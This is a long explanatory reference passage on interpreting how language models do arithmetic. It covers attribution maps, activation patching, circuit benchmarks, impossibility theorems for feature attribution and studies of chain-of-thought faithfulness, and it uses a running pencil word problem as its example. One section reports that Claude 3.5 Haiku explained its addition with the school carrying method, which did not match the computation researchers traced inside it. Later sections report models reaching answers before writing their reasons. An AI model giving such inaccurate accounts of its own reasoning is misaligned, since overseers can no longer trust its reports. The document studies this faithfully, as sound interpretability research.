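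It is best to write down what the map predicts before running the edits, because almost any result can seem to fit a map afterwards. Ye and colleagues test such predictions by reducing each map to a single number, such as the total score of the words they plan to change, and predicting that the answer will change if this number is above a threshold. They then count how often the prediction is right across many problems. For word problems, the count should treat variants of one template as related, for the reason Długosz and colleagues give.

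Evaluators should also record the change in the target's logit, since a phrase can affect the logits without changing the answer. If changing "gives away" to "is given" lowers the logit difference between "7" and "17" from 4 to 1, the model still answers 7, but the verb has affected its output. The high score for "gives away" is a false alarm only if the logit difference barely moves. A model that passes all of these edits could still use internal shortcuts for multiplying 3 by 4, which changes to the wording wouldn't reveal.

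## Finding the calculation inside the model

A heat map can show that the 3 and the 4 in the pencil problem contributed to the answer 12, but not whether the model multiplied them, retrieved "3 × 4 = 12" as a memorized fact, or narrowed down the answer with several rough rules. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, teaching material on attribution, therefore recommends combining attribution with circuit analysis, which looks for the internal components and connections that carry out a task.

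Most of a transformer's computation happens in its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and its feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, each of which outputs a single number called its activation.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching measures what a component contributes by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "12 − 5 =", the last step of the pencil problem, and "12 + 5 =".

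1. Run the model on "12 − 5 =" and store the activations.
2. Run it on "12 + 5 =" and record how strongly it prefers "17" to "7".
3. Run "12 + 5 =" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value, and record how far the preference moves toward "7".

If the preference moves, the component carries something that differs between the two problems, such as the sign or the result.

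De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, express this movement on a fixed scale. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the one with the flipped sign, and $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ the model's answers to them. For any run $z$, the preference is

$$m(z) = \log P(\hat y \mid z) - \log P(\hat y' \mid z)$$

and the rescaled version is

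$$M(z) = \frac{m(z) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

so $M$ is 0 for the flipped prompt and 1 for the original. With invented numbers, let the preference for "7" over "17" be 4 on "12 − 5 =" and −6 on "12 + 5 =". If overwriting one neuron raises it from −6 to −1, then $M$ is 5/10, and that neuron restores half of the difference.

The second prompt plays the same role as the comparison input for a heat map. Flipping the sign finds components that distinguish subtraction from addition, but it can miss those that represent the 12, since both prompts contain it. Pairing "12 − 5 =" with "14 − 5 =" would find those instead.

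The direction of copying matters too. If either of two neurons can make the model subtract on its own, copying one of them from the subtraction run into the addition run has a large effect. But copying one from the addition run into the subtraction run does nothing, because the other neuron still makes the model subtract.

Patching every neuron separately takes far too long in a large model. Llama-3.1 8B has about 460,000 feed-forward neurons, and each needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

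$$\text{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{x'}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and the slope comes from the run on the flipped prompt. If a neuron's activation is 2.5 for "12 − 5 =" and 0.5 for "12 + 5 =", and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.2. The true effect could be 0.5 if the slope gets steeper between the two activations. This method is gradient × input applied to neurons inside the model. Averaging the slope over several points, as integrated gradients does, again reduces the error.

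### How well the methods find circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on the same tasks. Its arithmetic part has about 75,000 questions, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", that add or subtract numbers of up to two digits. The circuit results for arithmetic all come from Llama-3.1 8B, which gets 95% of the additions and 89% of the subtractions right. These results leave out Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B because they split numbers into digits, and GPT-2 can hardly do the task.

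The benchmark has its own measure of faithfulness. To test a circuit $C$, it keeps the circuit's connections and replaces everything else with activations from the second prompt. It then computes

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is now the difference between the logits of the two correct answers, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −6 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then $f$ is 8/10.

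The measure compares a circuit, which is part of the model, with the whole model. A score of 1 means that the circuit separates the two answers as strongly as the full model does. The measure doesn't compare the circuit with any method of adding or subtracting, so a circuit can get a perfect score even if nobody knows what it computes.

Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarize the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The table gives CMD on arithmetic.

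| Method | CMD |
|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.26 |
| Information flow routes | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, whole components | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching, single connections | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, single connections | 0.00 |

Whole components do worse partly because the benchmark counts each one as all of its outgoing connections, which makes the circuits large. A distance that rounds to 0.00 means the circuit matches the model closely from roughly 1% of the connections upward, so Llama's preference between the two answers depends on a small part of the network.

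It is less clear that the methods find the right connections. Mueller and colleagues checked this on a small model trained to use a known circuit for a non-arithmetic task, completing a sentence with the correct name. They scored each method by how often it ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it, where chance is 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Attribution patching of single connections scored 0.73, but exact activation patching, which it is meant to approximate, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for the exact method, which is slow. They also note that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. Leave-one-out has the same problem when words are redundant, because it removes them one at a time.

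### Matryoshka attribution

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the scores. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, mostly keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components, and moves the activations of the others toward their values on the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model favors the original answer more strongly. Because $k$ keeps changing, training produces a single ranking that should work at every circuit size, with each smaller circuit nested inside the larger ones.

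The method ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 across all models and tasks, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The average includes tasks other than arithmetic, but the method beat the runner-up by at least 46% on every combination of model and task, including those with arithmetic.

The full model has a faithfulness of 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the original answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does, averaged over sizes and tasks. The method achieves this by leaving out components that weaken the preference for that answer. This is useful for finding the components that help, which is the purpose of CPR, but the resulting circuits don't match the model's behavior. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and CMD is the area between that curve and 1. A CPR of 5.6 therefore implies a CMD of at least 4.6, which would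 be far worse than the CMD of random circuits.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives little weight to small circuits. They propose another measure, compactness, which counts how often a circuit still prefers the original answer and gives small circuits much more weight. On compactness, their standard version beats integrated gradients for some kinds of component and is slightly behind for others. A variant that trains more on small circuits beats integrated gradients on compactness but scores somewhat lower on CPR than the standard version. The method also trains on almost exactly the quantity that CPR measures, which probably explains part of its lead on CPR, as with some of the deletion tests.

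### Looking for a carried 1

The benchmark's other arithmetic test looks for a specific step of a calculation. In school addition, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, because 7 + 5 is 12. If a model works this way, some part of its hidden state should record whether there is a carry. Mueller and colleagues test this by copying the candidate part from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into a run on 17 + 25. If the part represents the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

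In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer in 66% of cases at its best layer, and in 52% on average across layers. Copying the entire hidden state reached 46% at its best layer. Results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance. By contrast, the same kind of test was up to 96% accurate in Gemma and 93% in Llama for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues conclude that these models may have no carry variable, or may store one in a form that their methods can't separate from other information.

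A similar test would suit the pencil problem when the model answers without written working. The question is whether the model forms the intermediate 12 at all. We could copy part of the hidden state from a version with 2 boxes of 12 pencils, which makes 24, into the original problem. The new answer would depend on what that part holds:

| What the copied part holds | New answer |
|---|---|
| Number of boxes (2) | 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 |
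| Pencils per box (12) | 3 × 12 − 5 = 31 |
| Total number of pencils (24) | 24 − 5 = 19 |
| Nothing the model uses | 7 |

An answer of 19 wouldn't be conclusive, because a part that holds both factors before the model multiplies them would give the same result. But an answer of 3 or 31 would show that the part holds only one factor.

### Many small rules

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis*, used activation patching on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found that early layers process the numbers and the operator where they appear in the text. Attention then carries this information to the last position, where feed-forward blocks in later layers produce information about the result. To separate the result from the numbers, they also changed the numbers while keeping the result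 the same, like changing 3 × 4 to 2 × 6. Patching the late feed-forward blocks then had much less effect, as expected if those blocks carry the result.

That account shows where information travels in the model, but not how the model calculates the answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in the late feed-forward blocks of models such as Llama 3 8B. It found that the important neurons follow simple rules, or heuristics, and found neither a general algorithm nor a table of memorized sums. A neuron may respond when an input number or the result falls in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided, and then raise the logits of the answers that fit.

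In an invented example, "12 − 5 =" activates one such neuron that responds to results between 5 and 9 and another that responds to results ending in 7. The first raises the logits of "5" to "9", and the second raises those of "7", "17" and "27". Neither neuron determines the answer alone, but both raise the logit of "7". Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem, which lowered accuracy more than disabling the same number of other important neurons.

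Arora and colleagues found the same two attention heads near the top of their rankings for subtraction, addition and sums about months. Nikankin and colleagues used different methods and also found these two heads, which is reassuring.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) adds that the neurons fall into groups by digit position. One group handles the units, another the tens and another the hundreds, and changing one group's activations mostly changes the corresponding digit of the answer. The paper reports such groups both in models that read a number as one token and in models that read it digit by digit.

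These results blur the earlier distinction between calculation, keyword matching and recall. A model with enough of these rules gives the right answer when 3 boxes become 6 and ignores the brother's age, so it passes every test for a calculating model. But its accuracy depends on how well the rules cover the numbers in the problem. If several rules are missing for some range of numbers, the model could fail in that range even though the heat map looks the same.

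*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The Anthropic researchers traced how it computes 36 + 59 in a single pass. One path estimates that the sum is around 92. Another works out that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the two paths give the answer, 95.

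When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation is plausible and correct, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts written by people, but learned to add by predicting answers. A heat map wouldn't have exposed the mismatch, because both methods use every digit of both numbers.

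The tracing method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a more readable approximation, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They checked the main findings by intervening on the original model. In the example, the model answers without writing out any steps. A model that writes out the carrying step before it answers may well use the written digits.

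### The same sum in digits and in words

Most circuit studies use bare expressions such as "44 + 22 =", but word problems can also spell numbers out, as in "three boxes". De Varda and colleagues tested whether models use the same circuit for digits and number words. They gave 2,000 additions and subtractions to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, and applied attribution patching to the feed-forward neurons at the last position of the prompt. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and each prompt included one solved example.

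Accuracy depended heavily on the format. For each format, the researchers also compared the highest-scoring 1% of neurons with the highest-scoring 1% for digits. Overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
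| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the top neurons for English words are also top neurons for digits. Two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.005, so the circuits clearly share some neurons, but most of the top neurons differ. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English and Spanish. The trend in Italian was the same but wasn't statistically significant.

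Because accuracy is low, de Varda and colleagues chose an unusual target. They compare the answers the model gives to the original and the flipped prompt, whether or not those answers are correct. The standard approach, which Mueller and colleagues use, explains the correct answer. That works when a model is right 95% of the time, but when it is wrong on more than nine problems in ten, scores for the correct answer describe a circuit that would produce that answer, not the one the model used.

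The same reasoning applies to any explanation of a mistake. If a model answers 16 to the pencil problem because it added the brother's age, the 9 may get a low or negative score when attribution is computed for "7". Attribution computed for "16" should show that the 9 contributed to the answer.

Their choice means the method can't use a problem for which the model gives the same answer with plus and with minus, because $m(x)$ and $m(x')$ are then equal and the formula divides by zero. De Varda and colleagues drop these cases, so their results don't cover the models' worst failures, in which they ignore the sign altogether.

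They also added up the scores of the digit circuit's neurons for each problem. In 12 of the 13 models, English problems with a higher total were more likely to have a correct answer. The model was almost always wrong when the total was low, and success was far from certain even when it was high. Actual activation patching of the whole circuit supported this. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the model tended to solve the problems on which copying the circuit's activations restored more of the preference.

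This is good evidence that the circuit contributes to the calculation, but it doesn't identify the calculation. De Varda and colleagues say they can tell whether two formats engage the same neurons, but not what those neurons compute. The circuit also isn't clearly better than a much simpler measure for flagging likely wrong answers. For Llama-3.1 8B, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens predicted correctness about as well as the circuit in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

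### Unexplained failures on MATH

All of these results concern sums of two or three numbers. The most direct attempt to explain mistakes on longer problems was much less successful. Tan and colleagues compared the first wrong token in each solution with a replacement, but could use only 37 (40.7%) of their 91 MATH failures from Qwen3-0.6B. They most often excluded a failure because no suitable replacement token existed. They excluded some others because the model did not prefer the wrong token by a logit difference of more than 1.

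They began with a heat map from AttnLRP. If the map didn't explain the error, they built an attribution graph, with a node for each token at each of the model's 28 layers and edges that show how much relevance passes from one node to another. For an instruction-following mistake, the graph could show at which layers the wrong word overtook the right symbol.

On MATH, a substantial share of the failures remained unexplained even with the graphs. Tan and colleagues show this share only as a bar in a chart, but their figures on annotator agreement give an idea of its size. In the first round, two people judged 16 MATH cases, and only 5 went on to the next stage, which was reserved for cases with an explanation. That would leave 11 of 16 unexplained. This estimate is rough at best, because the two annotators agreed on only half of the cases before they discussed their criteria. Agreement later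 rose to 88%, but that figure is reported only for coding problems.

Their explanation for the poor result is that the graphs are too coarse. A hidden state in Qwen3-0.6B is a list of 1,024 numbers, and the graph adds up the relevance of all of them:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_{k} R_{i,k}^{(l)}$$

where $i$ is the token, $l$ the layer and $k$ the position in the list. If one entry contributes 3.0 toward the wrong digit and another contributes 2.9 toward the right one, the node shows only 0.1. Digit circuits and heuristics of the kind found in small sums would largely disappear in such a total.

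Their example is the failure mentioned earlier, in which the model continued $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ with a 0 instead of a 1. They did not trace the calculation of the power through individual neurons, which they left for later work, so their explanation for the failures is still a hypothesis.

The model may also have done no such calculation. Raising 1.0175 to the 20th power in one pass is hard for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the 0 may be little more than a guess. One of their own graphs, for a different MATH problem, offers some support for this. The preference for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from the marker at the start of the text and from tendencies built into the model, with very little from the reasoning it had written. A more detailed graph of that problem might still show little contribution from the reasoning.

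The heat maps could still be faithful despite these failures, because they found tokens that the errors depended on. In a separate test on 60 failures from all four benchmarks, including MATH, masking the tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest always stopped the wrong token from being the model's top prediction. This took 1.7 masked tokens on average, compared with 3.7 for plain gradients, which also failed in a few cases.

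A simple intervention could show whether searching through the neurons is worthwhile. Changing 1.0175 to 1.018 raises the power to about 1.429, so the digit after "1.4" should be 2 instead of 1. If the model computes the power even roughly, the logit of "2" should rise relative to that of "1". If the difference between the two logits barely changes across many such interventions, the model probably isn't calculating the power at that point.

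## What a faithful explanation of step-by-step arithmetic must show

Integrated gradients scores of 6, 6 and −5 for $f = ab - c$ look like a record of the pencil arithmetic, with the product shared between its two factors and the 5 taken away. But a function can get the same scores without multiplying anything:

$$g(a, b, c) = 2a + 1.5b - c$$

With 3 boxes, 4 pencils per box and 5 given away, $g$ also returns 7. Its slopes are the same everywhere, so with zeros as the comparison input, its integrated gradients are 2 × 3 = 6, 1.5 × 4 = 6 and −5. Its Shapley values are also 6, 6 and −5.

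Another rival, $h$, has memorized the number 12. It returns $12 - c$ when $a$ and $b$ are both present (here, nonzero) and $-c$ otherwise.

| Input | $f$ (multiplies) | $g$ (adds) | $h$ (stored 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 3, 4, 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| $a$ deleted | −5 | 1 | −5 |
| $b$ deleted | −5 | 1 | −5 |
| $c$ deleted | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| $a$ and $b$ deleted | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| $a$ changed to 5 | 15 | 11 | 7 |

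Deleting one number distinguishes $g$ from $f$, because deleting the number of boxes lowers $g$'s output by only 6. No deletion can distinguish $h$ from $f$, because their outputs match whichever numbers are missing. Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and deletion tests are therefore identical for $f$ and $h$. Integrated gradients does distinguish this version of $h$, because the slopes of $h$ for $a$ and $b$ are zero and the scores add up to −5 instead of 7. But if the stored 12 faded in gradually, at the same rate for both inputs, $a$ and $b$ would each score 6 again.

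Changing $a$ to 5 separates all three functions, but it still doesn't establish multiplication. The function $4a + 3b - c - 12$ also gives 7 on the original numbers, and it agrees with $f$ after any change to a single number. To tell them apart, we have to change $a$ and $b$ together. With $c$ fixed,

$$f(a', b') - f(a', b) - f(a, b') + f(a, b) = (a' - a)(b' - b)$$

This is 25 − 15 − 13 + 7 = 4 for 5 boxes of 6 pencils, and 0 for any function that adds separate contributions from $a$ and $b$.

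### The impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that rivals like these exist for almost any pattern of scores. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the comparison input. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

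With one input, completeness requires the score of $a$ to equal $F(3) - F(0)$, so a score of 6 is compatible with an output that is rising, falling or flat around 3. For several inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that behaves in any chosen way near the original input, and they set its outputs farther away to produce any chosen score.

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether the output responds to changes in a number. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. In the worst case over all models in the family,

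$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin flip does equally well. The theorem requires a family of models rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are, and a comparison input outside the range of changes that the person cares about. It also assumes that the person sees only the scores. The proof uses continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values, which would include the numbers in a word problem.

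A method can lack a worst-case guarantee and still work most of the time, so the researchers also tested the methods on trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. These networks were small, so we don't know how often attribution scores mislead people about language models.

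The theorem doesn't rule out reliable attribution in every case. Every method recovers the behavior of a linear model. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes, but that helps little when the smallest natural change is from 3 boxes to 4. The theorem also doesn't apply to leave-one-out, which isn't complete.

Anyone can also run the model on changed inputs instead of relying on attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, over 90% of the time, whether a model responds to changes in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. Word problems need far fewer runs. Trying every number of boxes from 1 to 9 takes eight extra runs, and trying every combination of 1 to 9 boxes with 1 to 9 pencils takes 80.

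### Six things to establish

The following list is this reference's synthesis, not a published standard. Each item has a test on the pencil problem.

1. **Which quantities the model used.** Blank each number in turn. The logit of "7" should fall for the 3, the 4 and the 5 but not for the brother's 9.
2. **Whether their values mattered.** Replace each number with another one. If blanking the 3 lowers the logit of "7" but changing it to 5 doesn't, the model needed some number there, as $h$ does, but not that one.
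3. **Which operation joined them.** Change two numbers separately and then together. A model that multiplies answers 15 for 5 boxes, 13 for 6 pencils per box and 25 for both. One that adds separate contributions would answer 21 for both.
4. **Which intermediate results it formed, and in what order.** The 12 isn't inevitable. A model could take away one full box and one more pencil, which gives 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. If some internal state holds the 12, replacing it with a state that holds 24 should change the answer to 19, but only if the replacement comes before the subtraction.
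5. **Whether the written steps carried the result.** Change the written "12" to "14" and let the model continue. An answer of 9 means that it used the written number. An answer of 7 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the step or corrected it.
6. **What the model will do on changed problems, including its errors.** Write down the predicted answers before running the model. If the explanation is that the model has learned rules of thumb for small products, it should predict roughly where those rules fail and what wrong answers result.

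### When the answer takes shape

Researchers disagree most about whether models use the steps they write to reach their answers. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, conclude that they do. They gave nine open models (3 to 34 billion parameters) problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three solved examples showed the models how to write out every step, which for this problem means B = 2 + 3 = 5 and then A = 1 + 5 = 6. Eight of the nine models were almost always right.

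Kudo and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers) to read each variable's value from the model's hidden states, and recorded where a probe's accuracy first passed 90%. In every model, this happened only during the written working, usually shortly before the model wrote the value. While Qwen2.5-7B was still reading the problem, the best probe for the final answer was right 17.9% of the time, which is probably no better than always guessing the most common digit. The best probe for B, the first sub-answer, was right 50.5% of the time, or 67.4% in the 32-billion-parameter version. So these models had partly worked out B in advance, but there was no sign that they had worked out the final answer.

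Probes alone can't establish this. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a model may not use information that a probe can read. It may also hold an answer in a form that a simple probe can't read. Kudo and colleagues therefore also replaced hidden states with those from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the states at the last written steps often switched the final answer to the other problem's answer, but replacing the states at the original problem's equations rarely did. When the model was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", its output depended on the states at "B = 5" and hardly at all on those at "B = 2 + 3". It seems to have copied the written result instead of adding again.

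This is good evidence about where the answer comes from once the steps exist. It is weaker evidence about whether the steps were necessary, because the written text stayed the same. Changing the states at the original problem couldn't change the steps, so the experiment couldn't detect any influence the problem had on the answer through them.

The steps weren't always necessary either. When the solved examples contained only final answers, Qwen2.5-7B still got 77.8% of the problems right. The best accuracy of probes predicting the final answer as the model read the problem also rose, from 17.9% to 40.8%. The model may do more of the calculation in advance when it doesn't write out the steps.

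### Altering the written steps

Studies that alter a model's written reasoning have often found that the answer doesn't change. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They either cut its reasoning short or inserted a mistake written by another model and let the tested model continue from there. When they inserted a mistake, the answer changed about 52% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but only 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over the positions of the mistake.

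Without writing out its steps, the model got 28% of the AQuA problems and 96% of the easy science questions right. It also relied heavily on its steps for a set of logic questions, even though they raised its accuracy by only one point, from 42%. How much the model relied on its steps seems to correlate more closely with how hard it found the questions than with how much the steps helped.

Lanham and colleagues then varied difficulty by using sums of 2 to 16 numbers, and measured how often models gave the same answer with and without written working. Agreement rose with model size and fell with difficulty. They took this to mean that larger models rely less on their steps, but a model that is right both times gives the same answer whether or not it used its working. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found a very close correlation between a normalized version of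 this measure and accuracy, and argued that the measure is too simple.

Later studies mostly altered the steps. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the final steps did less damage than inserting a wrong value, and that larger models depended less on the visible steps. The study leaves open whether larger models do so because they reason better internally or because they have memorized the problems. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the steps with an ellipsis or a mistaken version that implied the opposite answer, and reports that models had often reached an answer before writing their reasons.

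Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) provide the clearest comparison across model sizes in *Fragile Thoughts*. They gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to each of 100 GSM8K problems, then the same beginning with one wrong result. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for six of the models.

| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
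| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

In one problem, GPT-4o mini received the incorrect step "42 + 14 = 54", halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, Gemini 3 Flash received "40 − 7 = 89", called it a typo and continued with 33. Gemini had to read the step to reject it, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the written working.

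*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) measured how often models recover from altered numbers and operators within a single response. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) compared recoveries that the written text justifies with those it doesn't. The two kinds of recovery reacted differently to interventions, which suggests that they come from different mechanisms.

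### Difficulty, size and the kind of alteration

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the role of difficulty by altering a number or operator in one step of a model's own correct solution and letting the model continue. Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on a set of harder multistep calculations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%. The size of the altered number hardly mattered. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model rarely followed the altered steps, but did so more often on the hard reasoning tasks (16.8%) than on GSM8K (5.1%).

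Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of alteration. These figures understate the importance of the type. They measure difficulty by ranking the problem sets, so the share attributed to difficulty includes the effects of every other difference between the sets. Within the hard calculations, altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, compared with only 18.6% for misleading statements in words.

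The type of alteration may also explain why two findings about Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K appear to conflict. Jia and Mu found that the model followed about 12% of altered steps, while Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that a wrong result lowered its accuracy by 35 percentage points. The model can still copy the correct product if "3 × 4 = 12" is changed to "3 × 7 = 12", but not if it is changed to "3 × 4 = 14". The first experiment may have included many alterations that left the result intact, whereas the second always replaced it. The second also used GSM8K's reference solutions instead of the model's own, which could matter too.

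Difficulty and size probably both matter because they affect whether the model can get the right value without the written step. A model that can multiply 3 by 4 in one pass can compare its own 12 with a written "14". If Maya had 347 boxes with 86 pencils each, a small model would have to rely mostly on the written product. With a larger model or smaller numbers, the model can compute more of the products itself. The pattern may not hold for very small models. On six of the eight sets of questions, Lanham and colleagues found that their 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after written working more often than both larger and smaller models did, perhaps because the smaller ones couldn't make good use of the steps.

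This doesn't fully explain the result from Kudo and colleagues, whose models depended on written steps even for single-digit sums. The results probably differ because those steps were never visibly wrong. A model may copy a written 12 when nothing contradicts it, but redo the multiplication when the written number is 14. If so, the written steps supply the answer in ordinary use, even if the model could compute it without them. Altering both the text and the hidden states on the same problems would test this.

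Neither kind of experiment shows whether the steps describe what happened inside the model. Jia and Mu note that a model could ignore its written steps even if they describe its internal calculation correctly. Steps can also lead to the right answer without describing that calculation. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) had GPT-4o mini write out the steps of its solutions without intermediate results, then carry them out with arithmetic tools but without seeing the problem. It reached the right answer for 98.1% of the GSM8K problems it had originally solved. The steps were evidently good instructions, but so was Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1, which didn't match what researchers found inside the model.

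### What scores and interventions can settle

This table applies the list to the pencil problem. The traced scores are ones like CAGE's.

| What to establish | Input scores | Traced scores | Internal interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 3, 4 and 5 but not 9 | mostly, if the model answers at once | mostly | yes |
| Uses their values | only if the comparison input has other numbers | only if the comparison input has other numbers | yes, if the two runs differ only in a value |
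| Multiplies, then subtracts | no | no | partly |
| Forms the 12 before the 7 | no | only if the 12 is written | yes, if the answer moves as predicted |
| Takes the 12 from the written step | no | partly | partly |
| Answers changed problems as predicted | no | no | partly |

The earlier invented map gave 0.55 to the boxes sentence, 0.45 to the giving-away sentence and 0 to the brother's age. If deletion tests confirm these scores, they support the claim that the response drew on the first two sentences. They don't show that the value 3 mattered, because the method blanked whole sentences. The score of 0 also doesn't fully rule out an effect of the brother's age, since CAGE sets negative scores to zero.

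Traced attribution scores only partly show whether a model uses a written step, because they hold the response fixed. Intervening on the model's internals comes closer to identifying the operation it performs. Researchers have found rough rules this way that can suggest where a model will fail, but the model still has to be run on those problems to check.

Five of the six items can be tested without scores or access to the model's internals. Those tests need only edited text and the model's outputs, or its token probabilities for the first two items. The exception is an intermediate result that the model never writes down.

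Yang has some evidence that attempts at changed versions of a problem help predict success on new problems. A language model predicted whether attempts at new problems from five small groups in MATH would succeed. Its average error was 0.85 when it had a summary of attempts at changed versions of one problem, and 4.63 when it had only repeated solutions to the original. Two of the five groups account for more than 90% of this improvement, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

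### When a partial explanation is enough

Few people who debug a model need all six items. Madsen and colleagues define interpretability as a guarantee for specified questions, not as an understanding of every neuron. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task before choosing a method that addresses it directly. If a model answers 16 to the pencil problem, an engineer may only want to know whether it added the brother's age. Changing the 9 to an 8, as in the earlier test, would show this regardless of how the model multiplies.

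A partial explanation can also help developers fix a model. Nguyen gives the example of a summary with an invented fact. Scores for the source document alone may point to a misleading passage, while scores that also cover the summary written so far may point to a problem in how the model continues its own text. Each set of scores is incomplete but can help with a different fix. Kudo and colleagues found that when Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong sub-answer, their probes had often read the right one from its hidden states a few tokens earlier. They don't know why the model lost the right value, but knowing where it did so can help a developer look for the cause.

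This is a convincing case for partial explanations of single errors, but it is a mistake to treat the explanation of one error as an explanation of how the model solves problems. An engineer who finds that the model added the brother's age might instruct it to ignore ages. The model would then solve the pencil problem correctly, but it might still add the number of the shelf where Maya keeps her boxes.
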